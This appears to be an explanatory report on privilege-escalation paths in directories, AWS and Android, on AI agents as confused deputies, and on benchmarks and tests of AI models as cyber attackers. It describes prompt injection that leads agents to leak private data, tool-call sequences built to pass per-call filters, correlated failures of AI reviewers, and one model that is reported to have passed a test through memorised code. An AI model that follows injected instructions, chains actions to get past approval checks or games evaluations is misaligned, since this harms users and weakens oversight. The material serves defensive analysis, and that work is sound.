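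The same report also describes a flaw in VMware's ESXi, which runs many virtual machines on one server. ESXi gave full control to any directory group with a particular name, no matter who had created it. In several companies, SpecterOps found indirect routes to this group from the group of all authenticated users. Thousands of people could therefore potentially take control of the servers, even if a list of the group's members showed only a handful of administrators.

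Attackers have also used such routes. A later white paper by SpecterOps (2025) describes a ransomware attack by the group Storm-0501, which moved between accounts until it controlled a company's directory, then entered the company's cloud directory through weaknesses in the accounts that synchronise the two. SpecterOps argues that tools for managing permissions could not have stopped the movement between accounts, because they check only explicitly granted rights. SpecterOps sells an alternative to those tools, so the case is better evidence that attackers chain permissions than that other products fail.

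### Cloud accounts

The cloud example with Alice and the export role is one of a growing number of documented cases. In 2018 Spencer Gietzen listed 21 permissions and combinations of permissions on Amazon's cloud, AWS, that allow privilege escalation. Rhino Security Labs' *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation* announced the list and came with a script that checks each user in an account for these permissions.

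Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) describes paths by which a user or role can extend its own permissions or take on those of another. The worst lead to control of the whole account. A practice environment built in 2021 covered 31 paths, and a public library had 65 by December 2025.

The threefold increase includes both new paths and old ones that nobody had written down, so it does not mean that AWS became three times as dangerous. Amazon keeps adding services that can run code with a role's permissions, and each one can create new paths. Researchers also find older paths missing from the published lists. For example, the lists included a path through a service that creates resources from a template, but not the equivalent path through a second version of the service that creates the same resources in several accounts.

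A combination in the catalogue also works only under certain conditions. For example, permission to change the code of existing cloud functions gives a person no additional rights if the account has no functions, or if no function has a role with more rights than the person already has. Something must also call the function for the new code to run. A person who also has permission to call it doesn't have to wait for someone else to do so, and Datadog Security Labs lists that larger combination separately.

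Scanners have not kept up with the catalogue. The open-source tools that Datadog evaluated all missed the same 27 of the 65 paths (42%). An earlier comparison, from 2021, found that each of four tools detected 14 to 22 of the 31 paths known at the time. Both results reflect which rules the tools contain, so a scanner can report an account as safe only because it has no rule for a new service.

haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths*, a comparison on a personal blog, reports coverage from 7% to 93%. But 25 of its 57 paths come from the catalogue of cloud-audit, one of the tools in the test, and the blog appears to belong to that tool's maker. On the other 32, a tool called Prowler did best. The blog also notes that the tools have different main purposes, so a low score does not make a tool useless.

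These comparisons count the kinds of path that AWS allows, not how many customers' accounts contain one. Good public data on that are hard to find because companies rarely publish the permissions in their accounts, and security vendors' surveys of their own customers aren't representative. A survey would also have to use a fixed set of rules, since a scanner updated to detect 30 new paths could report more vulnerable accounts even if no customer had changed anything.

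### Applications that lend their permissions

On a phone, each application has its own permissions. A user might let a messaging application send texts and refuse the same permission to a game. If the messaging application sends texts on request from any other application, the game can send texts through it without having the permission.

Felt, Wang and colleagues looked for this form of the confused deputy problem on Android in *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011). They examined 872 applications: the 16 that came with the system, the 756 most popular free ones and the 100 most popular paid ones. They counted an application as at risk if it had a significant permission and also accepted requests from any other application through a part that can run in the background. They found 320 such applications, or 37%.

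An application at risk is not necessarily vulnerable, because it might accept only harmless requests or check who is sending them. The researchers examined 50 of the applications that accepted outside requests and found one that checked the sender to protect a background component.

The researchers then searched the system applications for actual flaws. Eleven of the 16 applications were at risk. A program traced function calls from each public entry point to operations that require permission, and the researchers built a test for each path it found. They confirmed 15 flaws in five applications, all present on every Android 2.2 phone. The Settings application, for example, would switch Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off for any application that sent it the right message. Its developers had meant the message to come only from Settings' own buttons.

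The count of 15 is a minimum, because the program could not follow some kinds of calls and Android's permissions were only partly documented. The figures also describe phones from 15 years ago, but they are still a useful measure of how often developers who had permission to do something accidentally made it available to others.

As a remedy, Felt and colleagues had the operating system reduce an application's permissions after it received a message from a less privileged one. This blocked every attack they had built. However, some applications might then need to request additional permissions to get help from other applications.

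### AI agents as holders of permissions

An AI agent with access to email and files is also a deputy. Like the Tymshare compiler, it has authority from one party and takes input from another. The compiler received only a file name from its user, but a language model reads instructions and data as the same kind of text, so it may follow an instruction that a stranger has placed in an email or on a web page. This is called *prompt injection*, and developers have no dependable way to prevent it.

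In June 2025 the software developer Simon Willison gave a rule for recognising dangerous agents, which he called the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three of these:

1. access to private data
2. exposure to content that an attacker could have written
3. a way to send information out

Suppose a clinic has an assistant that reads incoming email, looks up patient files and sends replies. A stranger could email it instructions to look up a file and send the contents to an outside address. The clinic has permitted each of these actions. Removing any one of the three abilities would block this attack but make the assistant less useful.

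Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check should supervise it. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, which covers only external communication. An assistant that processes untrustworthy input and can read and delete patient files, but cannot send anything out, would pass Willison's test and fail Meta's.

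Both rules let an administrator label each tool with the properties it adds and check whether an agent's tools cover all three, instead of examining every group of three tools. The labels need care, because a tool that only fetches web pages can still send information out in the address it requests.

An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and can post in public might publish something false, even without access to private data. Several agents can also break the rule together while each obeys it. Suppose one agent reads web pages and writes notes, and another reads the notes, opens patient files and sends email. The second agent has all three properties if the notes count as untrustworthy, but someone who looks only at its list of tools may assume the notes are internal documents. As with McCullough's machines, the administrator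 has to check the combined system.

*STAC* (Li et al., 2025) measured whether agents carry out harmful sequences of tool calls when each call looks harmless alone. For example, an agent might copy a file into a folder and later make that folder public. An automated system generated 483 such cases and confirmed that each sequence worked in a test environment. It then wrote conversations to lead an agent through the steps. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the models, including GPT-4.1, and the best defensive prompt cut the success rate by up to 28.8%.

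The 90% figure is the rate at which agents complied with sequences that the researchers had chosen because they worked. It does not measure how often such sequences exist in companies' systems or arise in ordinary use, and the models are now well over a year old. The study does show why a filter that approves tool calls one at a time is a weak protection. In the folder example, copying the file and publishing the folder are both common tasks, so the filter can detect the danger of the second only if it has a record of the first.

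### Approval by a second person

Many companies require another employee to approve sensitive actions. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter in a Google book on secure systems, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues discuss reviews of emergency access that bypassed the normal controls. They explain that a teammate can notice when somebody repeatedly opens an unusual resource without a good reason, because the teammate knows what an action does and why a colleague might need it. They also warn that reviews can become rubber stamps, and that each team may miss an attacker who does only one or two odd things before moving on to another team.

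Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that access management systems assume people with stable roles and fairly predictable behaviour. An agent that exists for a few minutes has no habits for colleagues to learn. Permission frameworks for agents came third in importance among the priorities in their agenda, which more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations helped rank.

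One problem is the number of requests. If an employee's agents ask for 300 approvals a day and each takes a minute to consider, the employee spends five hours a day reviewing them. At five seconds each, the reviews take 25 minutes, but the employee can do little more than click "yes".

Companies could have a second agent do the reviewing, but Gekker and colleagues point out that agents trained on similar data are likely to make similar mistakes and may fall for the same malicious text. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, both approve 1%. If 80% of the requests that fool the first also fool the second, both approve 8%, so adding the second reviewer only reduces wrongful approvals from 10% to 8%. Correlation between searches similarly makes it more likely that two of them find the same flaw.

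Gekker and colleagues recommend giving each agent a short-lived identity with permissions for one task, instead of all the permissions of the person who started it. They prefer human review, hardware restrictions or formal proofs to review by other agents. They also suggest letting agents take tentative actions that the system can reverse if a reviewer later rejects them. This would work for changes to a draft document, but not for an email containing patient records, which a company cannot take back.

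Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services, including one that makes monitoring tools for agents. RAND arranged independent peer review because of these interests. Their argument about correlated mistakes doesn't depend on trusting them, but the strength of the correlation in permission reviews still needs to be measured.

Some existing controls transfer to agents more easily. Google attaches a structured reason, such as a customer's case number, to certain sensitive actions. A program can then check that the employee opened the records of the customer who asked for help. The same check works on an agent's actions and takes no reviewer's time.

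### Tests of language models on configurations

Most studies of AI and security test whether models can find or exploit flaws in code. Few test whether a model can find dangerous combinations of permissions in a company's systems, and the available results come mainly from security vendors.

The clearest positive result is the discovery of new kinds of escalation path. *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (Art, June 2026) reports more than a dozen previously unknown paths on AWS. Language-model agents suggested the paths, and Art used conventional tests to try each one in a laboratory environment because models also propose attacks that do not work.

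Art created the library that had 65 entries six months earlier, so he could judge what was new, and a dozen additions is substantial. But the announcement of his talk doesn't include a success rate, and a workflow designed by a leading expert is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the same model. Still, a graph program could not have produced his result alone, because the model proposed new rules.

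Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a system called Zealot to test whether agents could carry out a whole attack. One agent assigned work to three others. The first mapped the network, the second attacked web applications and collected credentials, and the third handled the cloud services. As Digital Today reported in April 2026, the researchers placed deliberate weaknesses in an isolated Google Cloud environment and told the system what data to extract, but not how. According to SC Media's *AI-driven cloud attacks reach ‘functional’ maturity, says Unit 42*, Zealot combined reconnaissance, exploitation, privilege escalation and data theft with little human guidance.

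Unit 42 concluded that AI doesn't necessarily create new openings for attackers but lets them exploit well-known configuration mistakes much faster. The researchers had planted the weaknesses in the test environment, so they knew it contained an attack route. The test therefore supports the claim about automation but doesn't show how well the agents would do in an account where such routes are rare or absent.

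Expert Insights' *Agentic AI Red Team Takes Control of AWS in Seconds* reports the security company Skyhawk's claim that a static attack-graph analysis of one client's account found no route from a low-privilege role to control of the whole organisation, but that Skyhawk's AI system found one by changing roles during the attack. Nobody outside the company could verify this, since the client was unnamed and the product was Skyhawk's own. Even if the claim is accurate, the reason may be a flaw in that particular analysis, since a graph program with a rule for changing roles could have found such a route.

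eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* reports a real intrusion in which an attacker tried and failed to take on administrative roles, then gained control through an existing function with an overly powerful role. Public catalogues already listed that kind of path. A scanner could have warned the owner beforehand, and an expert without AI could have used the same path, though perhaps not as fast.

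Skyhawk's unverified test is the only one of these that compares an AI system with a graph analysis of the same environment. A fair comparison would need accounts with known routes, similar accounts without any, and a record of false alarms, time and cost. Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) provides much of this material. It contains more than 100 deliberately vulnerable AWS environments, some with routes that take several steps or cross between accounts. In one, four identities can reach a storage bucket although only one has direct access. But the solutions are public, so a model might have seen them in training, and testers would have to build new environments with unpublished solutions.

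### Ordinary software found these paths first

Little of this depends on AI. For company directories, the assumption that nobody tries all the combinations failed years before language models could try them. Dunagan and colleagues analysed almost 200,000 machines using 2009 hardware. Attackers have been able to download BloodHound since 2016, and SpecterOps' *10-Year BloodHound Anniversary Pt. 1* describes how its authors realised that the tool was mapping attack paths that already existed.

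Defenders therefore don't need an advanced model to start looking for dangerous routes. A company that has never run a graph program on its directory or a scanner on its cloud accounts can find many of them at little expense, and an attacker who uses AI will probably benefit from the same routes. Companies should be careful about blaming AI for an intrusion through a path that has been publicly listed since 2018.

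The objection is weaker for systems that nobody has modelled. BloodHound's developers had to work out what each relationship in Active Directory allows, which was worth the effort because so many companies use Active Directory. Few people would do the same for one clinic's rota software or a company's internal approval tool. A language model that can read the manuals and code could make such work practical, both for the clinic and for its attackers. Art's new paths support this for AWS, which has extensive documentation, but no comparable test covers small or private systems.

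After finding a route, defenders still have to close it. The researchers judged 1,745 of Heat-ray's 9,000 proposed changes acceptable, and each of those could still require talking to the people who would lose access. Even with those changes, 41 of the 1,000 starting machines led to more than 1,000 others. Dunagan and colleagues doubted that this number could reach zero, because administrators with important duties have to log in somewhere.

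## Controlled tests of AI systems as attackers

In a controlled test, an AI system attacks a target whose flaws the testers already know, so they can count both its successes and its failures. They can't do this in a search of real software, because nobody knows how many flaws the system missed. But someone has to build or prepare the test target, which can make it easier to attack than a real one.

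### Two DARPA contests and a study of GPT-4

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016. Without human help, seven automatic systems had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, prove each flaw with an input that triggered it, and patch their own copies. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) explains that the teams combined several techniques because each had its limits. The programs ran on a small operating system written for the contest, which made the task much simpler than attacking an ordinary computer. The winner, Mayhem, then played against human teams in the hacking contest at DEF CON and came last.

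In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4 on 15 published flaws in real software. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when given their public descriptions, but only one (7%) without the descriptions. None of the other models they tried exploited any, and neither did two widely used scanning tools. GPT-4 could therefore often exploit a flaw that someone had described but could rarely find one. Critics replied that exploits for many of the 15 flaws were already on the web, which the agent could search, so part of its success may have come from adapting other people's work.

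DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. Organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects, and seven finalists' systems searched for them. By DARPA's count, the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. The average cost is per task, so it isn't the cost of finding one flaw. The 54 flaws are a combined total, and any single system would have found fewer.

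The contest also doesn't show how much of the work the language models did. According to Bajaj and colleagues, teams relied mostly on traditional techniques at the start, when the models were weaker, and were using much more AI by the final.

### How benchmarks score an attempt

CyberGym, a widely used benchmark, contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. In its standard setting, Level 1, an agent receives the source code from before the fix and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The testers run this input on the old and fixed versions, and the attempt succeeds if only the old version crashes. If both crash, the input has probably hit some other flaw.

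Other levels give the agent more or less information. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the same model scored five times as high at the level with the most information as at the level with the least. A CyberGym score therefore means little unless the tester also reports the level.

Scores on CyberGym have risen quickly. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports 66.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives later figures from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI: 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 84.5% for its own GLM-5.3. Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 differ by about 21 of 1,507 tasks, a gap that chance could easily produce. Developers reported these scores themselves, and on 18 August noze found no entry for GLM-5.3 on the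 CyberGym maintainers' leaderboard.

Success on CyberGym requires only a proof of concept. ExploitBench, which Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built, measures how far a model can get towards a working exploit. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The agent receives a vulnerable build and the patch that fixed the flaw, as an attacker studying a newly released fix would. The benchmark checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the flaw to running any code the agent chooses in the V8 process.

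Cheng and colleagues explain how the scoring prevents false successes. For the lower tiers, a program compares what the agent's input does on the vulnerable and patched builds. For the higher tiers, the program repeats the attack with different random memory layouts, so an exploit that relies on one remembered address fails. No person or language model judges the result. A separate scan of the transcripts checks for other forms of cheating.

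In the results from May 2026, every model could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape V8's *sandbox*, the barrier that separates a web page's data from the rest of the process. It reached the highest tier on 21 of the 41 flaws, with six attempts at each. No other model reached that tier with the standard tools, though one did on two flaws with proprietary tools. Anthropic ran its own models, and the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts.

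SC Media reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has since scored higher than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report Z.ai's unverified scores of 78.0% for Mythos 5 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3. These two models have nearly the same score on CyberGym, so a benchmark that requires only a crash no longer distinguishes the strongest models.

ExploitGym covers a wider range of software, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to run code with rights it should not have and retrieve a *flag*, a secret value that the test generates each time. Mythos Preview retrieved the flag in 226 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 36. The counts fell to 157 and 15 when they included only tasks where a model judge found that the agent had used the intended flaw.

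This extra check makes sense when testing whether a model can exploit a particular flaw. An attacker would not care which flaw worked, so 226 of 898, or 25%, is the better measure of danger. These runs had protections such as address randomisation switched off, so success rates on a normally configured system would probably be lower, though more time could raise them.

### Prepared targets and remembered answers

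These benchmarks remove much of an attacker's usual work. The testers have already confirmed that a flaw exists, provided a vulnerable version of the program and, in most settings, explained roughly what is wrong. Someone attacking an unfamiliar product has to do all of this first and may spend days on code that turns out to be sound. In CyberGym's open-ended search, 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed new flaws, according to noze.

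Training data may also contain the answers to a test. A model trained in 2026 has probably processed the fixes, discussions and exploits for many flaws that became public in 2023. The security company Irregular looked for this problem in GLM-5.3 and found that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined in one flaw-finding test (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A model that recognises old code can still help an attacker whose targets run that code, but the test would overestimate the model's ability to find flaws in new programs.

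Testers can avoid the problem by using only flaws that became public after training ended. Cheng and colleagues did this with SCONE-bench, which measures how much simulated money a model can steal from *smart contracts*, programs that hold cryptocurrency. All 12 flaws in the updated version became public after 1 January 2026, later than any tested model's training data. Mythos Preview exploited each of the 12 within eight attempts and took $35 million in simulated money. The next best model took about $20 million.

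Memory of published exploits therefore can't explain that result. But the sample is small, and the totals depend heavily on how much money a few contracts held. Cheng and colleagues also report that the simulated revenue of Anthropic's models had been doubling every 0.7 months. Simulated revenue is a poor guide to growth in skill, since exploiting one rich contract can raise the total more than exploiting several small ones.

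One ExploitBench success also seems to have gone beyond anything published. The known exploits for a 2023 V8 flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. It used a plan that Lee and the author of an earlier exploit had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. Lee says no information about the technique was public.

### A simulated company network

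The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. One of its *cyber ranges*, networks built for practice attacks, imitates a company's network. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from exploring the network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 soon afterwards, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and did better than Mythos Preview on several shorter hacking puzzles. A later version of Mythos Preview reportedly succeeded in 6 of 10.

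Ten runs per model are too few to rank these models. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and finished nine runs between them, a split at least as uneven as three and six would happen about 37% of the time. The tests are much stronger evidence that models can now finish the attack at all.

Completion rates on long attacks also exaggerate differences in skill. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 30% of its runs would succeed at each step 96.3% of the time, because 0.963³² ≈ 0.30. Raising the per-step rate to 98.4% would double the completion rate to 60%. At either per-step rate, the model might still fail almost every time on a network that required 200 steps.

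AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long each task takes a human expert. The usual method, which the research organisation METR applied to software tasks, fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon* *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Some estimates use an 80% success rate instead, which gives a shorter horizon.

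In December 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, the newest models were ahead of that pace. Doubling every eight months means growing about 2.8-fold a year, while doubling every four months would mean growing eightfold. Forecasts based on these growth rates are sensitive to the longest tasks in the test. Few tasks take an expert several days, and testers must often estimate how long those take a person instead of measuring it.

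AISI's company network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who would then shut the attacker out, an attacker would get through unnoticed only 19% of the time. A model that finished 30% of its undisturbed runs would then finish about 6%. The drop would be smaller if the model learned to set off fewer alarms, or if it finished before anyone read the alert. Attackers who try many companies may accept a low success rate.

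Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on multistage attacks, and Pogorelec reports that it completed 3 of 13 scenarios. The scenarios differ from AISI's network, so the result does not show whether GLM-5.3 is better or worse at such attacks than Mythos Preview.

### Comparisons with people

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic target, a live university network. Ten professionals, six existing AI agents and a new agent called ARTEMIS looked for vulnerabilities on about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS reported nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were correct. The researchers ranked it second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester.

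Nobody had planted flaws in this network or told the participants where to look. But the university had authorised the test, so the agents did not face defenders trying to keep them out. ARTEMIS made more false reports than the professionals and had trouble with tasks that required a graphical interface. Ten professionals on one network are also a small sample. But the models in ARTEMIS date from 2025, and newer ones have done much better on the exploit benchmarks.

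Expert help still made a difference in a Linux kernel experiment by Bajaj and colleagues. Their agent, which used Opus 4.6, worked out the cause of a crash in several hours without help. It then spent two days failing to get past a kernel protection while writing an exploit. A human expert found a way around the protection using an unrelated part of the kernel, and the agent completed most of the remaining steps with some further guidance. Bajaj and colleagues concluded that complex flaws in a well-protected kernel still require human expertise at critical points. They did not test Mythos Preview, which wrote its many kernel exploits in ExploitGym with protections switched off, so neither result shows whether the strongest models still need such help.

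These comparisons provide little evidence about whether a beginner with AI could do an expert's work. AISI grades its short tasks from "technical non-expert" to "expert" by the skill a person would need without the model, so the grades don't measure how well a non-expert does with its help.

Some companies nevertheless claim that beginners can now carry out such attacks. Forescout tested 50 models in 2026 and found that all could complete its basic vulnerability research tasks and half could produce working exploits on their own. A year earlier, 55% had failed the research tasks and 93% the exploit tasks. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the best models no longer needed complicated prompts, which Forescout took to mean that inexperienced attackers could use them. That is plausible, but the tests did not include inexperienced people, who might choose the wrong target, fail to set up the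 software or believe a false report.

Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. These engineers could already program and had colleagues who were security experts. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many attempts failed. A stronger test would randomly assign beginners to work on the same unfamiliar targets with or without an AI model, and compare them with experts. Published cybersecurity trials of this kind are hard to find.

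In a test by Anthropic, researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined the flaws into a working exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. In the Common Criteria calculation, eight hours scores 0 for elapsed time. Even with 6 points for the researchers' expertise, the attack would probably need only Basic attack potential. The test doesn't show whether someone with less expertise could have used those 20 minutes as well.

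### The lag of open-weight models

An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor how people use it. Restricting access to a closed model can therefore keep its level of skill from attackers only until an open-weight model matches it.

In mid-2026, open-weight models still seemed far behind Mythos at writing exploits. Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media that they had not caught up in turning suspected flaws into working exploits. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later scored the open-weight Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model for cyber tasks in June.

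GLM-5.3 followed in August. In work for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Mythos Preview (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). On ExploitBench's V8 flaws, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to counts Kumari reports. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to become widely available in 6 to 12 months, but on this measure it took about three.

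Chance could easily produce a difference of six successes. If all the attempts were independent, the 95% range for the gap would run from about 3 percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 in Mythos Preview's. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the 410 attempts covered only 41 flaws, and a model that succeeds once on a flaw is more likely to succeed on it again.

The low success rates also understate what an attacker who keeps trying could do. If each attempt has a 12% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 72% chance of at least one success, though repeated attempts on the same flaw are unlikely to be independent.

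Anthropic sells a competing model and has restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its cyber skills, so it has an interest in how people see GLM-5.3. Other evaluators also found a large improvement. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write exploits was more than twice its predecessor's. On a harder internal test at Anthropic, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

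Estimates of the lag vary with the comparison.

| Estimate | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 and the leading US models | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Models on AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities of open and closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| *SoK* | Record scores on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |
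| *SoK* | First documented unattended use on real software | About 10 to 14 months |

AISI's estimate for 2025 was longer, at 6 to 10 months. *SoK* based its benchmark estimate on the models that set a new best score among open or closed models. It fitted a trend to each group and measured the gap between them in months. The plausible range was 5.4 to 10 months. The longest estimates in the table are upper limits, because a model counts only once someone has used it on real software and published the results.

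The lag between open and closed models can look short after one strong open release, but it grows again if closed models improve before the next one. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. By the time GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in writing V8 exploits, Anthropic already had Mythos 5.

The same lag also means a larger gap in skill when progress is faster. If closed models' time horizon doubles every *D* months and open-weight models follow *L* months behind, closed models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as open-weight models can. This ratio is about 1.4 with a four-month lag and an eight-month doubling time, and 4 with an eight-month lag and a four-month doubling time.

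Many attacks don't require the longest tasks that closed models can complete. *SoK* cites an Epoch AI test in which GLM-5.3 developed attacks against six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out. A model that trails the leaders can therefore still produce an exploit before many users have installed the fix.

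## AI searches of widely used software

When a model finds a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, it cannot be recalling the answer, because the flaw was not in its training data. The software's maintainers can also usually tell whether a report is right. In 2025 a language model could already find serious flaws in the Linux kernel, but its user had to pick them out from dozens of false alarms. By 2026 the best systems could check most of their own findings.

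### A known flaw and a new one

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Sean Heelan, 2025) describes a test of OpenAI's o3 on ksmbd, a file server that runs inside the Linux kernel. Heelan had already found a flaw in ksmbd by hand and wanted to see whether o3 could find it too. He used no agent or tools. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, explained what the server does, named the kind of memory error to look for, and asked it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He sent the same request 100 times.

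The model found the flaw in eight runs. In 66 it reported no bug, and Heelan counted 28 false alarms. (These counts add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.) Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw three times, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. If the first model and Sonnet 3.7 were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between their results would still occur about one time in five.

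If the runs were independent, 28 of them would give o3 a 90% chance of finding the flaw at least once. A low success rate therefore does not matter much if runs are cheap and someone can recognise the right answer, which was the hard part. When Heelan gave the model about 12,000 lines, it found the known flaw in only one run of 100. The other reports included a flaw he had not known about, involving how simultaneous connections share data. He put the ratio of useful reports to useless ones at about 1 to 50. At 20 minutes a report, someone who knows the code would spend about 17 hours reading for each real flaw.

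Heelan also learned from the new report that the fix he had proposed for the first flaw was incomplete. When he went back to o3's reports on that flaw, he found that o3 had made the same mistake in some and avoided it in others. He concluded that such models could make experts much more productive but were not about to replace them.

Google's Big Sleep agent reported zero-days in real software in 2024, according to *SoK*, a November 2026 preprint by researchers at NIST and two universities. Big Sleep planned and ran each search itself, but people still had to prepare targets or help when it got stuck.

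### What Mythos Preview found

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic spent about a month searching real software with Claude Mythos Preview before publishing their results in April 2026. The oldest flaw they found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its careful audits, for 27 years. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers network connections.

The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in all, the average cost would be about $500 per finding, not counting the time people spent checking them.

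Another search, of the video library FFmpeg, cost roughly $10,000 over several hundred runs. Nearly every major service that handles video uses FFmpeg, and researchers have written papers on how to fuzz such libraries. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability when developers reorganised the code in 2010. Only a video very unlike normal ones triggers the flaw, and a fuzzer that randomly alters normal videos is unlikely to produce one. Anthropic doesn't rate the flaw as critical and thinks it would be hard to exploit, so the case is better evidence of what fuzzers miss than of danger to users.

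Both examples are successes that Anthropic chose to publish, so a broader test gives a better idea of how often the models fail. Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, places where a program accepts outside data, in about a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash in each run from 1 to 5, where 5 means full control of the program's execution. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes of grades 1 and 2 and a single crash of grade 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of grades 1 and 2 and a handful of grades 3 and 4, and it took full control of ten fully patched programs. About nine in ten of its runs found no crash, and about one in 700 ended in full control.

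The gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was widest in writing exploits. Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to find flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control 29 more times. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version, and the exploits worked on the JavaScript engine alone, without the other protections of a complete browser. The experiment was more like the benchmarks than a search for unknown flaws. In separate work, Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities into an attack that escaped a browser's protections.

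Anthropic engineers without security training asked an AI model for one of the most serious kinds of flaw, which lets an attacker run code on a machine remotely, and had a working exploit by morning. In April, outsiders could check very little of this work, because over 99% of the flaws found were still unfixed and Anthropic kept the details private. It instead published a *hash* of some of the reports, which is a short code computed from each document. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can compute the code again and confirm that the text has not changed since April, but this can't show that the report was right.

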